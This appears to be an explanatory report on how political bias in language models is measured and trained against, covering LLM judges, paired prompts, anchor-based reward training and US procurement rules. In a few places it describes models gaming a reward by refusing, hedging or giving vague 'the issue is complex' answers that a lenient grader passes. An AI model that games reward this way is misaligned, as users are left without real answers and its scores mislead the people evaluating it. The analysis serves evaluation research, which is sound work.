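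To calibrate the judges, Khetan and Khetan gave them three control answers. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the clearly left-wing answer scored 50.1 on average, the clearly right-wing one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6. Agreement on the benchmark was also high, with a weighted kappa (a chance-corrected measure, like alpha) of 0.84 to 0.91. Judges with different apparent leanings therefore agreed closely, even though they scored a balanced answer as left-leaning.

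Khetan and Khetan attribute this to how language models interpret neutrality, but I suspect that the scoring formula is at least as important. Each judge rates an answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits, and the benchmark calculates

score = sum of [weight × (trait rating − 10)]

Traits that count as left-wing have positive weights, and traits that count as right-wing have negative ones. "Nuanced pragmatism", which means balancing competing values, has a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" has a weight of −1. A balanced answer should do well on the first and badly on the second. If it gets 18 and 2, and a neutral 10 on the other eight traits, its score is

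0.875 × 8 + (−1) × (−8) = 15

This score is almost the same as the one the judges gave the balanced answer. Training a model to score 0 on this scale could make it more right-wing or just make it sound more certain.

The choice of centre also changes which model looks most neutral. In one of the study's tables, Grok's average is −7.8, the closest to zero of the eight models. Measured from the balanced answer instead, Claude is the closest, at 9.3 points, and Grok is narrowly the furthest, at 23.3. The study gives Grok's average as −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere, so this ranking is uncertain too. The study used one control answer of each kind, which is enough to reveal a problem with the centre but not to measure it precisely.

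### Comparing answers in pairs

Developers can avoid defining a midpoint by comparing two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation that pairs requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. One request might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policies, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. If a grader overrates both essays by the same amount, the error cancels out, as it did when Vlahos and colleagues subtracted one encyclopedia's rating from the other's.

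Anthropic's grader evaluates the two answers together instead of subtracting their scores, but neither method requires defining what a centrist essay would look like.

The method assumes that the two requests deserve equally good answers. This is reasonable for many disputes about values. But if the evidence strongly favours one side, as it does on whether humans are warming the climate, a model that defends both sides equally well will misinform some users. The assumption can also fail when one request is more extreme than the other or harder to fulfil.

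The grader's errors must also be the same for both sides. Suppose a grader rates left-wing arguments half a point higher than equally good right-wing ones. It will give a left-wing and a right-wing essay the same score only if the right-wing essay is actually half a point better, so training a model to earn equal scores would teach it to argue better for the right than for the left.

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded answers from six models on three measures. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both answers in a pair are helpful and have similar depth and evidence. The other two are whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

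| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The grader gave two competitors slightly higher scores than the Claude models, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own family. But the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

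An even-handed model can still write one-sided answers, as long as it does so for both sides. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but in only 46 per cent of its answers.

The evaluation covers single replies to short requests, mainly about American politics. It would miss changes that appear only after a user has revealed their politics over several messages, as in Timoneda's conversations.

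### Why two graders disagreed about Llama 4

On a sample of the same answers, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness 94 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time.

The models' figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs get the same verdict. The six models' average score was about 90 per cent. Two graders who each called 90 per cent of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Corrected for chance, agreement of 92 per cent is therefore only about

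(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

This is a rough estimate, because GPT-5 graded only a subsample and may have called a different share of pairs even-handed.

The two Claude graders' overall scores for the models had a correlation above 0.99, and those from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86. With six models, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.98.

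The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic examined the answers by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex and people disagree about it. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which one side got a clearly more persuasive argument. Sonnet 4.5 failed both kinds of pair.

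GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same grading instructions but applied different standards of even-handedness. A model trained on GPT-5's verdicts could learn to answer one side's requests with vague remarks about complexity, which Sonnet 4.5's verdicts would penalise.

### Scoring one answer at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation that scores each answer separately. It has about 500 questions, made up of five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five kinds of bias:

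- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The scale measures the amount of bias in either direction, so it needs a zero but not a midpoint between left and right. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wants don't score zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. If a developer trained a model to get the lowest possible score, its answers could move past the reference answers towards whatever the grader penalises least.

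The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than OpenAI's earlier ones, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). Strongly charged liberal questions made answers less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. OpenAI used its reference answers to check the grader, but published no figures for the grader's agreement with people or with other companies' models.

It also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this is a weak test. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

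### Results for the models of 2026

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran Anthropic's public pairs on newer models, using GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| Developer | 2025, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026, graded by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |

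Grok's lower score could come from the new model, the new grader or a different setup. A real change in the model is plausible, because Timoneda also found that Grok 4.3 treated liberal and conservative users differently.

The same study includes a stricter measure, called sentiment consistency. The model receives matching requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A judge looks for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats added for only one side, and rates each pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 per cent. These are averages of three-point ratings, so they don't mean that about 60 per cent of the pairs were biased. A model can score about 90 per cent on one test of balance and about 40 per cent on another.

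### What the companies say they train on

A company that publishes an evaluation may not train on its scores. In a separate description of its training, Anthropic says it has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward answers that fit written character traits. One trait is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers. Anthropic also instructs Claude on political topics in its system prompt. It doesn't say whether scores from the paired requests are part of the reward. But this training still requires judging how well an answer fits a trait, and an error in that judgment could shift Claude's answers.

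OpenAI says that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models, but doesn't explain how the training uses it.

Instructions alone may not be enough to make models more balanced without making them less helpful. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

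### Training between a left and a right anchor

Phan and colleagues also used a slant score directly as a reward. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, in three steps:

1. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, called anchors.
2. Qwen answered questions on the topic, and Gemini placed each answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 midway between the anchors.
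3. Training rewarded each answer according to balance × helpfulness, with the highest balance reward at 3.

The reward was balance multiplied by helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer earned nothing. Without the helpfulness factor, the model could have earned a high reward by refusing or hedging. For a separate set of questions, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. The training used about 500 questions of each kind, and GPT-5.5 judged the results.

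| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on paired subjects | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | 82% | 98% |

The trained model outscored every larger commercial model in the study on all three measures. This is good evidence that such training can make a model treat the two sides more alike, because the judge came from a different company than the training judge, and Anthropic's requests were quite unlike the training questions.

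It is weaker evidence that the answers ended up in the middle. Suppose the left anchor's true position is 1 but the right anchor is milder, at 4. Their midpoint is 2.5, so the training target would again be half a point too far left. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model would inherit any asymmetry in the anchors as its definition of balance. They checked the anchors of several models before choosing Gemini's, but didn't test anchors written by people.

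The tests with paired subjects might catch some of this lean, since a left-leaning model would probably criticise capitalism more harshly than socialism. But they wouldn't catch it if GPT-5.5 and Gemini shared a mistaken idea of the centre.

The midpoint may also be the wrong target. The researchers point out that the halfway position on an issue isn't necessarily the one most people would accept. They suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

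### Training on articles with labelled slants

A developer may have only slanted text to train on. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling the slant limits the harm from training on it. They wrote 3,240 new pairs of political requests and generated responses, each from one of four editorial perspectives ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the responses in three ways: with no labels, with the correct perspective labelled in each prompt, and with the labels shuffled so they no longer matched the responses.

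After training, the researchers asked for "unbiased" answers, using a label that hadn't appeared in the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers to Anthropic's 1,350 prompt pairs.

| Training | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted responses without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted responses with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted responses with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

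The shuffled labels are a useful control because they add the same kind of text to the prompts as the correct ones. They didn't help, so the benefit must come from the information in the correct labels. The model may have learned to connect each slant with its label, and so relied on that slant less when prompted for something else.

Correct labels prevented slightly less than half of the loss in even-handedness caused by the slanted data. The model without any of this training was still the most even-handed, though it also refused most often. Labelling can therefore limit the harm from slanted data, but developers would do better to avoid such data when possible.

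The labels were also unusually accurate, because the researchers knew which perspective they had requested for each response. A developer working with existing news articles would need people or a model to classify them. The experiment used shuffled labels to test the worst case, where classifications are no better than chance, but it doesn't show how many mistakes it would take to lose the benefit. The responses and the grades also came from closely related Claude models, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as an indication of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate.

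### Does a model's own score predict what it does?

Training a model to get a neutral score is more useful if the score predicts how the model behaves in other tasks. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested whether it does in eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They gave the models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. They then had the models detect hate speech and classify sentiment, both with no assigned political views and while playing people with various political views.

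Role-playing changed the questionnaire results a lot. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic scale by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. The effect on hate-speech detection was much smaller, though the two measures can't be compared directly. Across 13,320 texts about ten groups of people, the assigned politics and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability, from 0 to 1, that a model gave to "hate speech". A model that answers a questionnaire like a Marxist doesn't necessarily moderate content very differently.

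On the sentiment task, political roles lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while a centrist role lowered it by about 3. The task had only 30 topics, and the errors didn't follow a simple left–right pattern.

These experiments changed the political role a model was playing, so they don't show whether models with different default scores also behave differently. Debevc and colleagues have left the correlation between questionnaire scores and hate-speech detection to a later version of their study. With only eight models, a rank correlation would need to be about 0.74 or higher to be statistically significant.

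The study also shows why a score near the centre is a risky training target. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero on both scales, but its answers leaned left or right no more consistently than random answers would. A developer who rewarded scores close to zero would therefore reward a model whose answers effectively did not depend on the statements.

### What US federal contracts require

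The US government now requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, implements an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A second principle requires truthful answers to factual questions.

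Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vendors must always provide some basic documents, such as a usage policy. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias evaluations, and the memo gives paired political prompts as an example. The rules don't apply to national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to follow them there too. The rules expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

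The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns these principles into a detailed contract clause. By default, a model must not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible. They must also recheck compliance at least once a year, unless the government sets another schedule. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense, which may mean adjusting the model. If the contractor does not, the department can withhold payment. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles in October 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

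Neither the memo nor the Energy Department's clause sets a passing score, specifies a grader or explains how to find the political centre. A contractor using a grader with a half-point error could therefore move a balanced model to the left and report that it had removed bias.
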